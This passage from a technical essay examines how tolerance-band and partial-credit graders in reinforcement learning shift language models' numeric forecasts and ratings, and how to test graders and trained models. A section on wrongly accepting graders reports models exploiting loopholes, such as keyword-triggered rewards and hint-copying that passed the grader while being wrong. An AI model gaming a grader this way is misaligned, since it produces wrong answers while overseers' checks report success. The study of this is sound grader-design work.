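$$17{,}631 + 42.6^2 \approx 19{,}446,$$

which is almost exactly the best run's figure.

Coverage maximisation would produce this pattern. A model that forecasts short delays, where outcomes are most concentrated, is often right to within 5 minutes but far too low when a delay turns out to be long. A few forecasts that were far too high could also raise the squared error. Fang and colleagues infer that the models made occasional large errors, but don't say in which direction. They report neither signed errors nor the average forecast, so we can't tell whether the trained models forecast below the median, or by how much.

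The comparison with the classical model also mixes how well each model understands the alert with which number it aims for. The classical model is a support vector regression on features of the alert's text. Its usual penalty grows in proportion to the error once the error passes a small margin, so it aims somewhere near the median. Training rewarded the language model for close forecasts. In the running example with an exponential belief, moving the report from the median to 5 minutes raises the share of hits from 12.5% to 22.1% without any better understanding of the alert. Some or all of the trained model's 35% advantage could therefore come from aiming at a different number. A classical model tuned for hits within 5 minutes would have been a fairer baseline.

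### Three rewards on the same model

The comparison of the three rewards fits coverage maximisation less well. Fang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each one, using a 30-minute cut-off for partial credit and apparently the same width for pass/fail. The figures below come from the percentage changes they list.

| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Mean absolute error (minutes) | Mean squared error |
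|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit ($a = 1$) | 43% | 81% | 38.5 | 19,110 |
| Negative absolute error | 42% | 80% | 39.4 | 19,450 |
| Pass/fail | 39% | 77% | 40.6 | 19,590 |

The low figure for pass/fail in the first column is expected, because a 30-minute band rewards any answer within 30 minutes. In the exponential example, the best report under that band is 30 minutes, far from the report most likely to be within 5 minutes. The second column is harder to explain, because it measures exactly what the pass/fail run was rewarded for, and that run still came last. The run rewarded for low absolute error also finished with a slightly higher absolute error than the partial-credit run. If training had taken each model to its highest-reward answer, each would have come first on its own measure.

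Some of these gaps may be noise. The study lists two results for what seems to be a single setting, in which a distilled DeepSeek model replaces Qwen. Its 5-minute accuracy is 0.9% below the reference run's in one comparison and 4.9% below in the other. The absolute-error run's shortfall of 2.9% is well within that range, but the pass/fail run's shortfall of 10.6% is outside it. Fang and colleagues also saw other problems with the pass/fail reward. Several runs that used it lost accuracy near the end of training, and it was the only reward under which some runs finished below the classical models.

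One likely cause is a weak training signal. About four in five forecasts pass a 30-minute band, so on many alerts all eight forecasts pass and the model learns nothing from comparing them. For the absolute-error run, DAPO's filter is a possible cause, because it removes many of the longest delays from training even though the reward has no cut-off. However, plain GRPO doesn't use the filter, and its absolute-error run did about as badly.

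The effect of the prompt is a clearer sign that training stopped short of the highest-reward answers. When Fang and colleagues added a table of statistics for each type of incident, squared error fell by 17%, to about 15,900. This was a bigger change than any reward produced, and it left the error close to that of always predicting the average for the incident type. But partial credit, the reward used in training, also fell by 3.4% on the test incidents. Extra information can't lower the highest reward a model could get, so the run with the table must have ended below that maximum. Fang and colleagues suggest that the statistics anchored the forecasts too firmly.

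They also point out that 100 steps, with at most six hours per run, may not show what happens at larger scale. Nor did the models' outputs become more consistent in every run. Llama's entropy per token fell from between 5 and 6 to below 1 in most runs, but outputs became more varied for the mathematics model and in about half the runs with the distilled DeepSeek model. These measurements include the wording of the reasoning, so the final numbers may have followed a different pattern.

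### Changing the cut-off and the shape

If training moves forecasts towards the best report, changing $d$ and $a$ should shift them predictably. The next table compares forecasts from the Llama runs with the best report for the exponential belief.

| $d$ | $a$ | Best report for the exponential belief | Within 5 minutes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.6 | 47.1% | 39.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.0 | 45.4% | 38.3 |
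| 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 43.6% | 36.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 19.9 | 41.8% | 38.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 16.9 | 41.6% | 38.2 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 18.9 | 43.4% | 36.2 |

Widening the cut-off from 10 minutes to 30 with $a = 2$ raises the best report towards the median, which should reduce both the number of 5-minute hits and the absolute error. In the exponential example, hits would fall by about 25% and the absolute error by 14%. In the real runs, hits fell by 11% and the absolute error by 3%.

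The effect of $a$ doesn't match what we would expect if training moved models towards the best-paying report. With a 10-minute cut-off, lowering $a$ from 2 to 0.5 lowers that report by only a minute, which should raise both hits and absolute error by 2% or 3%. In the runs, hits fell by 7% and absolute error fell by 9%. The two runs with $a = 0.5$ also gave nearly identical results at cut-offs of 10 and 60 minutes, although the best-paying report for the exponential belief more than doubles between those cut-offs.

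Beliefs about real delays aren't exponential, so the sizes don't have to match. Still, $a$ seems to have changed something besides which answer earns the highest expected reward, perhaps how quickly the model learned. Fang and colleagues only recommend using a small $d$ and a large $a$ when tight accuracy is the goal. The results support that advice but don't show why it works.

### Image-quality ratings

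Several groups have used similar rewards to train models to rate the quality of photographs. The reference answer is the mean opinion score, which is the average of many people's ratings of an image. *Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on about 7,000 rated photographs, using GRPO with eight answers per image. The model rated each photograph from 1 to 5 and earned a reward of 1 if its rating was within 0.35 of the mean opinion score, and 0 otherwise.

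Li and colleagues repeated the training with six tolerances from 0.15 to 0.50. On test images from the same collection, the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings stayed between 0.918 and 0.933, and the rank correlation between 0.900 and 0.916. They conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning of the tolerance, which is fair for ordering images by quality.

Correlation can't show whether the tolerance moved the ratings up or down, though. For any constant $c$ and any positive $b$,

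$$\mathrm{corr}(bX + c,\; Y) = \mathrm{corr}(X, Y).$$

If three photographs have scores of 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the correlation is 1, yet every rating falls outside a tolerance of 0.35. Rank correlation is even less sensitive, since it changes only if the order of the ratings changes. A tolerance would affect these measures only if it shifted some photographs' ratings enough relative to others.

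The task is also poorly suited to detecting a shift. A model's uncertainty about an average of many ratings is probably close to symmetric, except near the ends of the scale, and a symmetric, single-peaked belief has the same best report at every tolerance. All five views would therefore predict nearly constant results.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, avoided tolerances by rewarding the model for putting images in the right order. The model rates each image six times. A formula turns the difference between each rating and another image's average rating into a probability that the first image is better, and the reward is higher when this probability agrees with people's scores. Averaged over eight datasets, this graded reward gave a rank correlation of 0.777, compared with 0.772 for a binary version. This is weak support for partial credit, and it doesn't show whether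 training shifts the ratings up or down, because adding half a point to every rating leaves every comparison unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on two datasets at once. Although they rescaled the scores to a common range for the model with the tolerance, its average rank correlation fell from 0.766 to 0.759, while the ranking model's rose from 0.777 to 0.791. They attribute this to the same number standing for different quality in different datasets. If they are right, a tolerance does tie a model to the level of its reference answers, even though the usual correlations don't measure that level.

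The spread of ratings also shrank. Wu and colleagues had the model repeatedly rate 20 images from each of four datasets at successive points in training. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single image fell steadily in all four datasets, which they interpreted as growing stability and confidence. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model was better informed. The reward formula uses the same spread for all six ratings of an image, and GRPO only compares those ratings with one another, so it doesn't reward any of them for keeping the spread wide.

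Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-IQA*, found a related problem with a pass/fail tolerance of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 5. They warn that the negative scores GRPO gives to misses can make a model's outputs "overly definite". To counter this, they set negative scores to zero whenever at least one answer in the group succeeds. They also replaced the number the model writes with an average of the whole digits from 0 to 4, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit, plus 0.5.

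Without the remedy, these probabilities became much less useful. The average of the two correlation measures fell from 0.931 to 0.735 on one of the training collections and from 0.709 to 0.487 on a collection of artificially distorted images. This is the most direct evidence from a tolerance grader that training can damage a model's distribution over answers. Jia and colleagues don't report how accurate the written ratings were in the same run, so the damage may have been limited to the probabilities.

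They also noticed that under standard GRPO, the reasoning before each rating quickly became very short while the ratings kept improving. They called this "think collapse" and added a reward for reasoning that makes the true score more probable. In that task, at least, the tolerance reward trained the model to guess quickly rather than think through its estimate.

### The pull of the starting model

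Many training runs penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting model's probability of answering $x$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{H(x)/\lambda},$$

where $H(x)$ is the hit probability. Fang and colleagues give the general form of this result. The penalty doesn't change which answers pay best. It leaves the model with a version of its original distribution, tilted towards answers with high hit probability, so an answer the starting model never gives stays at zero.

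The tilt depends heavily on $\lambda$. In the running example, an answer of 5 minutes has a hit probability about 9.6 percentage points higher than the median's. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the value Wu and colleagues used, that difference multiplies the odds of 5 against the median by about 11. A model that initially gave the median 20 times as often as 5 would still give the median more often afterwards. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the value in Q-Insight and in the transit runs with GRPO, the factor is about $e^{96}$, so in theory the model would almost never give the median.

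Many runs have no such penalty. Fang and colleagues switched it off for DAPO, and Jia and colleagues also removed it. In runs that keep the penalty, GRPO weakens its relative effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For pass/fail rewards, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the effect of the reward. The penalty can therefore explain why a model keeps some of its old answers under settings like Wu and colleagues', but not the transit results.

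### What the division by the standard deviation changes

The division also changes what training maximises. Suppose that for a particular reference answer, a share $p$ of the model's answers pass. Their rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, the average update is then

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

where $\nabla$ is the direction of steepest increase. Training with the division therefore climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the possible reference answers, whereas training without it climbs the average of $p$, the ordinary expected reward.

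The new objective rises steeply near $p = 0$, so it can favour spreading answers over several possibilities. For example, three candidates might have probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32% and be too far apart for one answer to be accepted for two of them. Always giving the most likely candidate scores $0.36 \times 2\arcsin 1 \approx 1.13$. Giving each candidate a third of the time scores more, $2\arcsin\sqrt{1/3} \approx 1.23$, although it earns the reward only a third of the time instead of 36%.

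Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. With $n$ answers per question, averaging over the possible numbers of hits replaces $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with

$$F_n(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{P(B \ge j)}{\sqrt{j(n-j)}},$$

where $B$ is the number of hits in $n - 1$ independent answers. The scores for the three candidates are then as follows.

| Answers per question | Even mix | Favourite alone |
|---|---|---|
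| 8 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Very many | 1.23 | 1.13 |

In groups of eight, the size used in the transit experiment and in Q-Insight, always giving the favourite answer scores slightly higher than giving a mix. The same reversal occurs with the exponential belief. Suppose a model answers 5 minutes 39% of the time, 15 minutes 24%, 25 minutes 14%, and so on in steps of 10, with each answer about 0.61 times as common as the one before. In a very large group, this mix scores 0.74, compared with 0.69 for always answering 5. In groups of eight, the mix scores 0.37 and always answering 5 scores 0.46. The division could therefore preserve a spread of answers in large groups, but it probably didn't do so in these experiments.

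With only two separate candidates, the model does best under this objective if it always gives the more likely one instead of splitting its answers between them. This is true for any group size, and it is also true without the division.

Jia and colleagues' remedy, dropping the negative scores, multiplies the average update by the share of misses, $1 - p$, so the push towards an answer fades as the model gives that answer more often. For two separate candidates, the best mix under the changed update then matches the model's belief exactly. If the model gives one candidate a probability of 60% and the other 40%, ordinary GRPO favours the first candidate alone, while the modified version favours a mix of 60 to 40. This leaves aside a special rule for groups in which every answer misses. The difference between the two updates would explain why the digit probabilities stayed informative only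 with the remedy.

Turtel and colleagues used a simpler method in their experiments on forecasting news events. They still subtracted the group's average but dropped both the division and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They argue that the division would make the size of each update depend on which forecasts happened to be in the group, and that the penalty would make training balance forecast quality against closeness to the starting model.

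With both removed, the trained models mostly did best on the measures they were rewarded for. Of the five, the model with the logarithmic reward had the best logarithmic score on 965 held-out questions, at −0.513, and the one with the Brier reward had the best Brier score, at 0.1648. These margins were small compared with the improvement from training. The model with the logarithmic reward, for example, had a Brier score of 0.1653, while the untrained model scored 0.1861. The trained models still differed in calibration, even though honest answers maximise the expected reward under all five reward functions. Two hundred training steps seem to have moved every model towards honest answers in different ways, without any of them fully reaching that target.

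### Answers that a grader wrongly accepts

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) provides further evidence by adding errors to graders during training. Moderate random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that follow a pattern, such as accepting certain wrong answers every time, can do lasting damage because a model can learn to produce those answers.

One of the added errors is close to a tolerance band, because the grader accepts wrong answers whose relative error is small. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the reward, which left little to learn from. Performance levelled off below what a correct grader would have allowed. Training didn't collapse, according to the paper, because rewarding an approximately correct answer still moves the model in roughly the right direction.

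Graders with unrelated loopholes did worse. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy on the paper's arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader also accepted answers containing the word "python". When the grader instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A loophole that worked only half the time had little effect, because the model gained too little by using it.

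The result for relative errors applies well to questions with exact answers. It weakens the argument that a tolerance does no harm because a correct answer always earns full marks. If a model already gets full marks for 12,651, the reward doesn't push it towards the exact count of 12,650. But the experiment shows a model stopping inside the band, not moving to a particular point within it, so it is only indirect evidence about where a model that forecasts delays would settle.

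*Checking the Checkers* reports that the damage in these experiments tracked the extra reward from the loophole multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. By this measure, in-between answers may be slow to spread. When the candidates were 100 and 108, the answer 104 beat 100 by only ten percentage points, and a model that works out its answer would seldom write 104 to begin with. Training is more likely to lead to forecasts of 5 minutes, because they are already common and earn 77% more reward than the median in the exponential example.

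Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when wrongly accepted answers crowd out correct ones. They divide a model's answers into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the grader accepts ($H$) and ones that it rejects ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely, and let $q$ be the wrong share of all accepted answers. Under idealised training on the grader's reward, without GRPO's division, that share grows when

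$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with $q$, so wrong answers can become more common simply because they are already common. In one of their simulations, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

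Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model on replacing digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model started from a mixture of examples in which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were answers the grader would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

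Near misses probably wouldn't take over as completely as hint-copying did. Copying a hint produces very different text from carrying out the replacements, so $s_H$ and $s_G$ differ a great deal. A count that is off by one, however, often comes from almost the same reasoning as the correct count. The two directions are then close together, both terms are small, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely, more or less together. The starting mixture also gave hint-copying an unusually strong advantage.

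Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone if the record's only information about correctness is the grader's verdicts. With a numeric grader, however, the reference answer is stored with each question, so a developer can check how far above or below it each accepted answer was. For forecasts, checking answers one at a time isn't enough. A forecast of 15 minutes for a 17-minute delay is good however the model arrived at it, and a tendency to forecast too low appears only across many alerts.

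## How to test a grader and a trained model

The grader is an ordinary program, so a developer can find many of its faults before training anything by feeding it made-up answers and checking the verdicts. Finding out which number a trained model has learned to report takes more work, because one forecast provides almost no evidence.

### Testing the grader

NVIDIA's guide recommends testing every such grader on cases that include a correct answer, the same answer in another valid form, a near miss that must fail, and replies with no answer or several. The last case matters for forecasts because a parser might read "between 5 and 15 minutes" as 5, as 15 or as nothing. The guide also recommends returning the extracted number along with the reward, so that a developer can see how the parser read the reply.

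Test answers should fall just inside and just outside the band on both sides of the reference. With a reference of 100 and a relative tolerance of 5%, the answers 95.1 and 105.1 are enough to find out what the grader measures the tolerance against.

| Tolerance measured against | 95.1 | 105.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | pass | fail |
| The larger number (isclose) | pass | pass |
| The model's answer | fail | pass |

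For whole numbers, the useful wrong answer to submit is the reference plus one, with references of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to ten million. If the grader first accepts this answer at a reference of $N$, its relative tolerance is between $1/N$ and $10/N$. Xin's audit used this test and found that the grader started accepting the wrong answer at 10,000. The tolerance does no harm if this starts above the largest count in the dataset.

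Each test should be run again with the signs of both the reference and the answer flipped, and the verdicts should stay the same. They won't if the code computes the allowance as 5% of the reference without taking the absolute value. For a reference of −100, the allowance is then −5, and since the error can't be negative, the numeric test rejects even −100. Flipping only one of the signs should always produce a failure, at least when the reference is well away from zero.

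The grader should also reject the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100, unless the question is about percentages. Factors of 10 and 1,000 are also worth testing because they show whether the grader accepts answers with a misplaced decimal point or grams confused with kilograms.

Developers should count crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a grader that crashes on every wrong answer appears to have caught them all. One of the graders in Xin's audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers it should have handled.

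The last test computes the lowest and highest answers that the grader accepts for each reference in the dataset. It then sorts all these endpoints and moves along the number line, counting how many accepted ranges contain each point. Wherever the count is two or more, a single answer passes for more than one reference.

Most of these overlaps are harmless, since no model will confuse the height of a bridge with a dose of insulin. The search is useful within groups of questions that a model might not be able to tell apart, such as one calculation under two versions of a formula. For example, it would show that 67 passes for both versions of the kidney equation. The point with the highest count in a group is also the best constant answer for that group. For train delays grouped by type of incident, it is the forecast with the highest average reward for a model that knows only the type. A developer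 can compare this point with the group's mean and median before training to see which way the grader will shift the model's forecasts, and how strongly. This is only a first estimate, because a model that extracts more information from the alerts will face different incentives.

### Testing the trained model

Hit rates don't show whether misses are too high or too low, so a developer should also record signed errors, meaning the forecast minus the outcome. The average signed error and the share of delays that outlast the forecast are enough to separate the main possibilities. If the belief is exponential with a mean of 40 minutes, a model that reports the mean has an average signed error of zero, and 37% of delays outlast its forecast. For a model that reports the median, the figures are −12.3 minutes and 50%. For one that always answers 5 minutes, they are −35 minutes and 88%. The standard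 deviation of a delay is 40 minutes, so a thousand test alerts would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 2.5 minutes.

An evaluator should group these errors by something known in advance, such as the type of incident or the forecast itself. Grouping them by the length of the actual delay makes even an unbiased forecaster look biased. For example, a model that correctly reports a mean of 40 minutes is an hour too low on every delay of 100 minutes. Even with the right grouping, forecasts may be too low because the model underestimates the chance of long delays, rather than because the reward shifted its point estimates. Comparing the model with the same model before this training, or with a copy trained on a different reward, helps separate the two explanations.

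Measuring accuracy at many tolerances is another useful check. The table compares two models with the same exponential belief, one that has learned to answer 5 under a 5-minute band and one that reports the median.

| Tolerance (minutes either side) | Always answers 5 | Reports the median | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 2.5% | +1.9 |
| 5 | 22.1% | 12.5% | +9.6 |
| 10 | 31.3% | 25.3% | +6.0 |
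| 20 | 46.5% | 52.1% | −5.6 |
| 40 | 67.5% | 81.6% | −14.1 |

The first model's lead is greatest at the tolerance used in training, and beyond about 16 minutes it falls behind. A model that had learned to read the alerts better would normally gain at wide tolerances too. A lead that peaks at the training tolerance is therefore a warning sign that the model has shifted its answers up or down. However, the model may instead have stopped improving once all its answers fell inside the band, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to train on. Signed errors can distinguish the two cases, because a model that has only stopped improving should still err in both directions.

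A third test compares the model's answers to individual questions before and after training. Before training, the developer samples a few hundred answers to each alert and computes their mean, their median and the midpoint of the 10-minute window that contains the most answers. After training, the developer checks which of the three is closest to the model's answer. The sampled answers may not match what the model's information supports. A developer can check this roughly by counting how often the real delay falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the samples, which should be about 80% of the time. With 200 samples, a window that holds 22% of the probability will often appear to hold 19% or 25%, so it is hard to tell which of several neighbouring windows is the fullest.

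The easiest test is to change only the announced tolerance. In one version of the prompt, a forecast counts as correct if it is within 5 minutes of the true value, and in another if it is within 20. A model that reports its median should give the same answer to both, while one that has learned to aim for the announced band should change its answer, as Gneiting's "Mr. Bayes" does when the score changes.

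Exponential delays are a bad choice here because the best report equals the tolerance, and a model might just copy the tolerance it was given. The lognormal belief from earlier, with a median of 100 and a mode of 37, avoids this overlap. Announced tolerances of 5, 20 and 50 should produce reports of about 37, 42 and 62. If a model were only copying, its report in the second case would move down towards 20 rather than up to 42.

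If the answer changes with the tolerance stated in the prompt, the model can adapt to a stated tolerance. It may already have had this ability before training, so the test should include the untrained version too. Even if the answer doesn't change, the grader may still have biased the model, because a model trained under a single unannounced band could have learned to forecast low however the prompt is worded.

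### Working out which quantity a forecaster reports

Economists have had the same problem with human forecasters. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) used a US survey in which forecasters give both a single prediction and probabilities for different ranges of economic growth and inflation. They compared each prediction with the mean, median and mode of the forecaster's own distribution. Most predictions were close to these values, and the rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy.

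The same comparison is easy to run on a language model, which can give a number in one reply and probabilities in another. It needs no outcomes, so a developer can use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. But it assumes that the stated probabilities match the model's real belief, and training on single numbers does nothing to keep them accurate.

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, needed only forecasts and outcomes. For each candidate quantity they computed something that should average zero if forecasters report that quantity:

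- For the mean, it is the signed error.
- For the median, it is +1 when the forecast is too high and −1 when it is too low.
- For the mode, it compares outcomes slightly above the forecast with outcomes slightly below it. Near a peak the density is flat, so the two should balance. No exact test exists, because no score elicits the mode, so the method uses a smooth window that narrows as the data grow.

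They then multiplied these values by things the forecaster knew at the time, such as the forecast itself. If the forecaster used that information well, the products should average zero too.

The second step, including the forecast in the test, can change the conclusion. In 3,916 forecasts from a New York Federal Reserve survey, people predicted their own earnings four months ahead. The simple averages ruled out the mean (p = 0.008) but not the median (p = 0.40). Including the forecast decisively ruled out the median as well, but not the mode (p = 0.77). People asked for their expected earnings seem to have given the most likely figure.

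Federal Reserve staff typically regard their forecasts of economic growth as modes, but when 192 of their quarterly forecasts were compared with the first published growth figures, they fitted the mean and not the median or mode. Forecasters may not know which quantity they report, which is a reason not to rely on asking a language model which one it reports.

Dimitriadis and colleagues note that when a distribution is symmetric, the mean, median and mode coincide and no test can separate them, and their method could not reject any of the three for the dollar–euro exchange rate. By their convergence rates, halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much data for the mean or median and about eleven times as much for the mode, so a failure to reject the mode is weaker evidence. The method also tests the choice of quantity and the quality of the forecast together. Among younger people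 on low incomes, it rejected every candidate, presumably because they misjudged their future earnings.

A model trained under a narrow band should produce forecasts that fit the mode but not the mean or median. This pattern alone doesn't show that the band caused it, because people in the income survey showed it without a grader, so the test needs to be run before and after training. A developer who knows the band can also test for its effect directly. If the density is smooth and a 5-minute band has moved the forecasts all the way to the best report, about as many delays should end 4 to 6 minutes after the forecast as 4 to 6 minutes before it.

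### An experiment with known answers

All of these tests rely on a guess about the belief distribution. With synthetic data, the developer can choose the distribution and calculate the specific estimate each reward should produce. Suppose every delay comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 minutes, and the alerts contain no clue about the delay's length. The developer trains four copies of one model on the same alerts, each with a different reward.

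| Reward | Predicted report | Average signed error | Delays longer than the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail within 5 minutes | 5 | −35.0 | 88% |
| Linear credit, reaching zero at 30 minutes | 16.9 | −23.1 | 65% |
| Negative absolute error | 27.7 | −12.3 | 50% |
| Negative squared error | 40 | 0 | 37% |

No published experiment seems to have done this with a tolerance band. The synthetic task in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* comes closest. The paper trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,200 draws from a known mixture of two bell curves and compared squared error with the distribution reward, but it measured accuracy and ranking, not which feature of the distribution the model reported. Turtel and colleagues changed only the reward across five otherwise identical runs, but their five rewards all have the same best answer, whereas the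 four best answers here are at least 10 minutes apart.

If the model began by answering "40" most of the time, the squared-error run could match its predicted result without the model learning anything. To prevent this, a short round of ordinary supervised training could first make the model give every whole number from 0 to 120 equally often. Its average answer would then be 60, so its answers would have to change in all four runs to match the predictions, and it would give each predicted answer often enough for training to reinforce it. The model should write only a number, so that reply length doesn't vary between runs. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, one reward led to replies about seven times as long as another, so the runs differed in computation as well as in reward.

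The training algorithm could also distort the result. *MaD-RL* (2026), a method for matching a model's answers to a target distribution, warns that GRPO's normalisation and clipping make the actual update differ from the theoretical one. The main runs should therefore only subtract the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation, clipping, or penalising drift from the starting model. Without the division, squared errors in the thousands would produce far larger updates than rewards of 0 and 1. Multiplying each of the four rewards by a constant, chosen so that all four start with the same spread, fixes this without changing which reports are best. An unreadable reply should receive the same reward as the worst permitted number.

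Three further sets of runs would serve as checks:

1. Delays from a bell curve centred on 40 minutes, for which all four rewards should lead to 40. If the reports still differ, something other than the best report is separating them.
2. A random reward, which should produce no consistent movement towards any number.
3. Standard GRPO with the division restored. This should pull the squared-error run down from 40 towards the median, and probably affect the others much less.

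Testers should repeat every run with several random seeds. When Turtel and colleagues repeated training with two of their rewards, using three seeds for each, small differences in overall performance depended on the seed.

If the four runs settle near 5, 17, 28 and 40, training does move a model to the answer with the highest average reward, at least in a simple case with nothing interfering. If all four end close together, the incentive exists in the reward but this kind of training doesn't make the model follow it, and worries about tolerance bands are mostly theoretical. If the reports are in the right order but fall short of the predictions, that would suggest training is slow, and longer runs should close the gap. Some shortfall is likely, because the rewards are nearly flat around their best reports. Answering 33 instead of 27.7, for example, raises the average absolute error by only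 about 1%. The reward drops faster with the band, where a model that answers 10 instead of 5 loses 12% of its reward.

A clean result would not show whether a model that reasons at length about a real alert behaves the same way. An intermediate step is to keep the real New York alerts but replace the durations with exponential draws whose mean depends on the type of incident, for example 20 minutes for one type and 60 for another. Squared error should then lead to reports of 20 and 60, absolute error to 13.9 and 41.6, and linear credit to 11.5 and 19.9. The 5-minute band should lead to reports of 5 for both types, so reading the alert would not increase the model's reward.

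With real durations, nobody knows the true belief, so exact predictions aren't possible. We can still test the order of the forecasts. A narrow band should produce lower forecasts than absolute error, and absolute error should produce lower ones than squared error. Each run should also beat the others on the measure it was trained on. Fang and colleagues already have the alerts, the training code and three of the rewards. They would need to add a squared-error run and a 5-minute pass/fail run, and publish the individual forecasts so that anyone could compute signed errors and accuracy at every tolerance.

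### Choosing a grader

- For an exact answer, such as a count or an algebraic expression, compare whole numbers exactly and use symbolic equality for fractions and roots. Give no credit for closeness. Run the off-by-one test up to the largest reference in the dataset.
- For a rounded calculation, such as a dose, state the formula and the number of figures in the question. Accept the rounding error that this implies and no more. Search for answers that pass under two versions of the formula.
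- For a measurement, such as a value read from a chart, a tolerance or partial credit is reasonable as long as errors are about as likely to be high as low. Set the width by how accurately a careful person can measure, and check the signed errors after training.
- For a forecast, name the quantity in the prompt and use the score that matches it. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time series forecasting, asks language models for the median and scores it as a median, because requests for many quantiles led to persistent formatting errors. Use a pass/fail band only if the user gains nothing from a forecast outside it, and state its width in the question.
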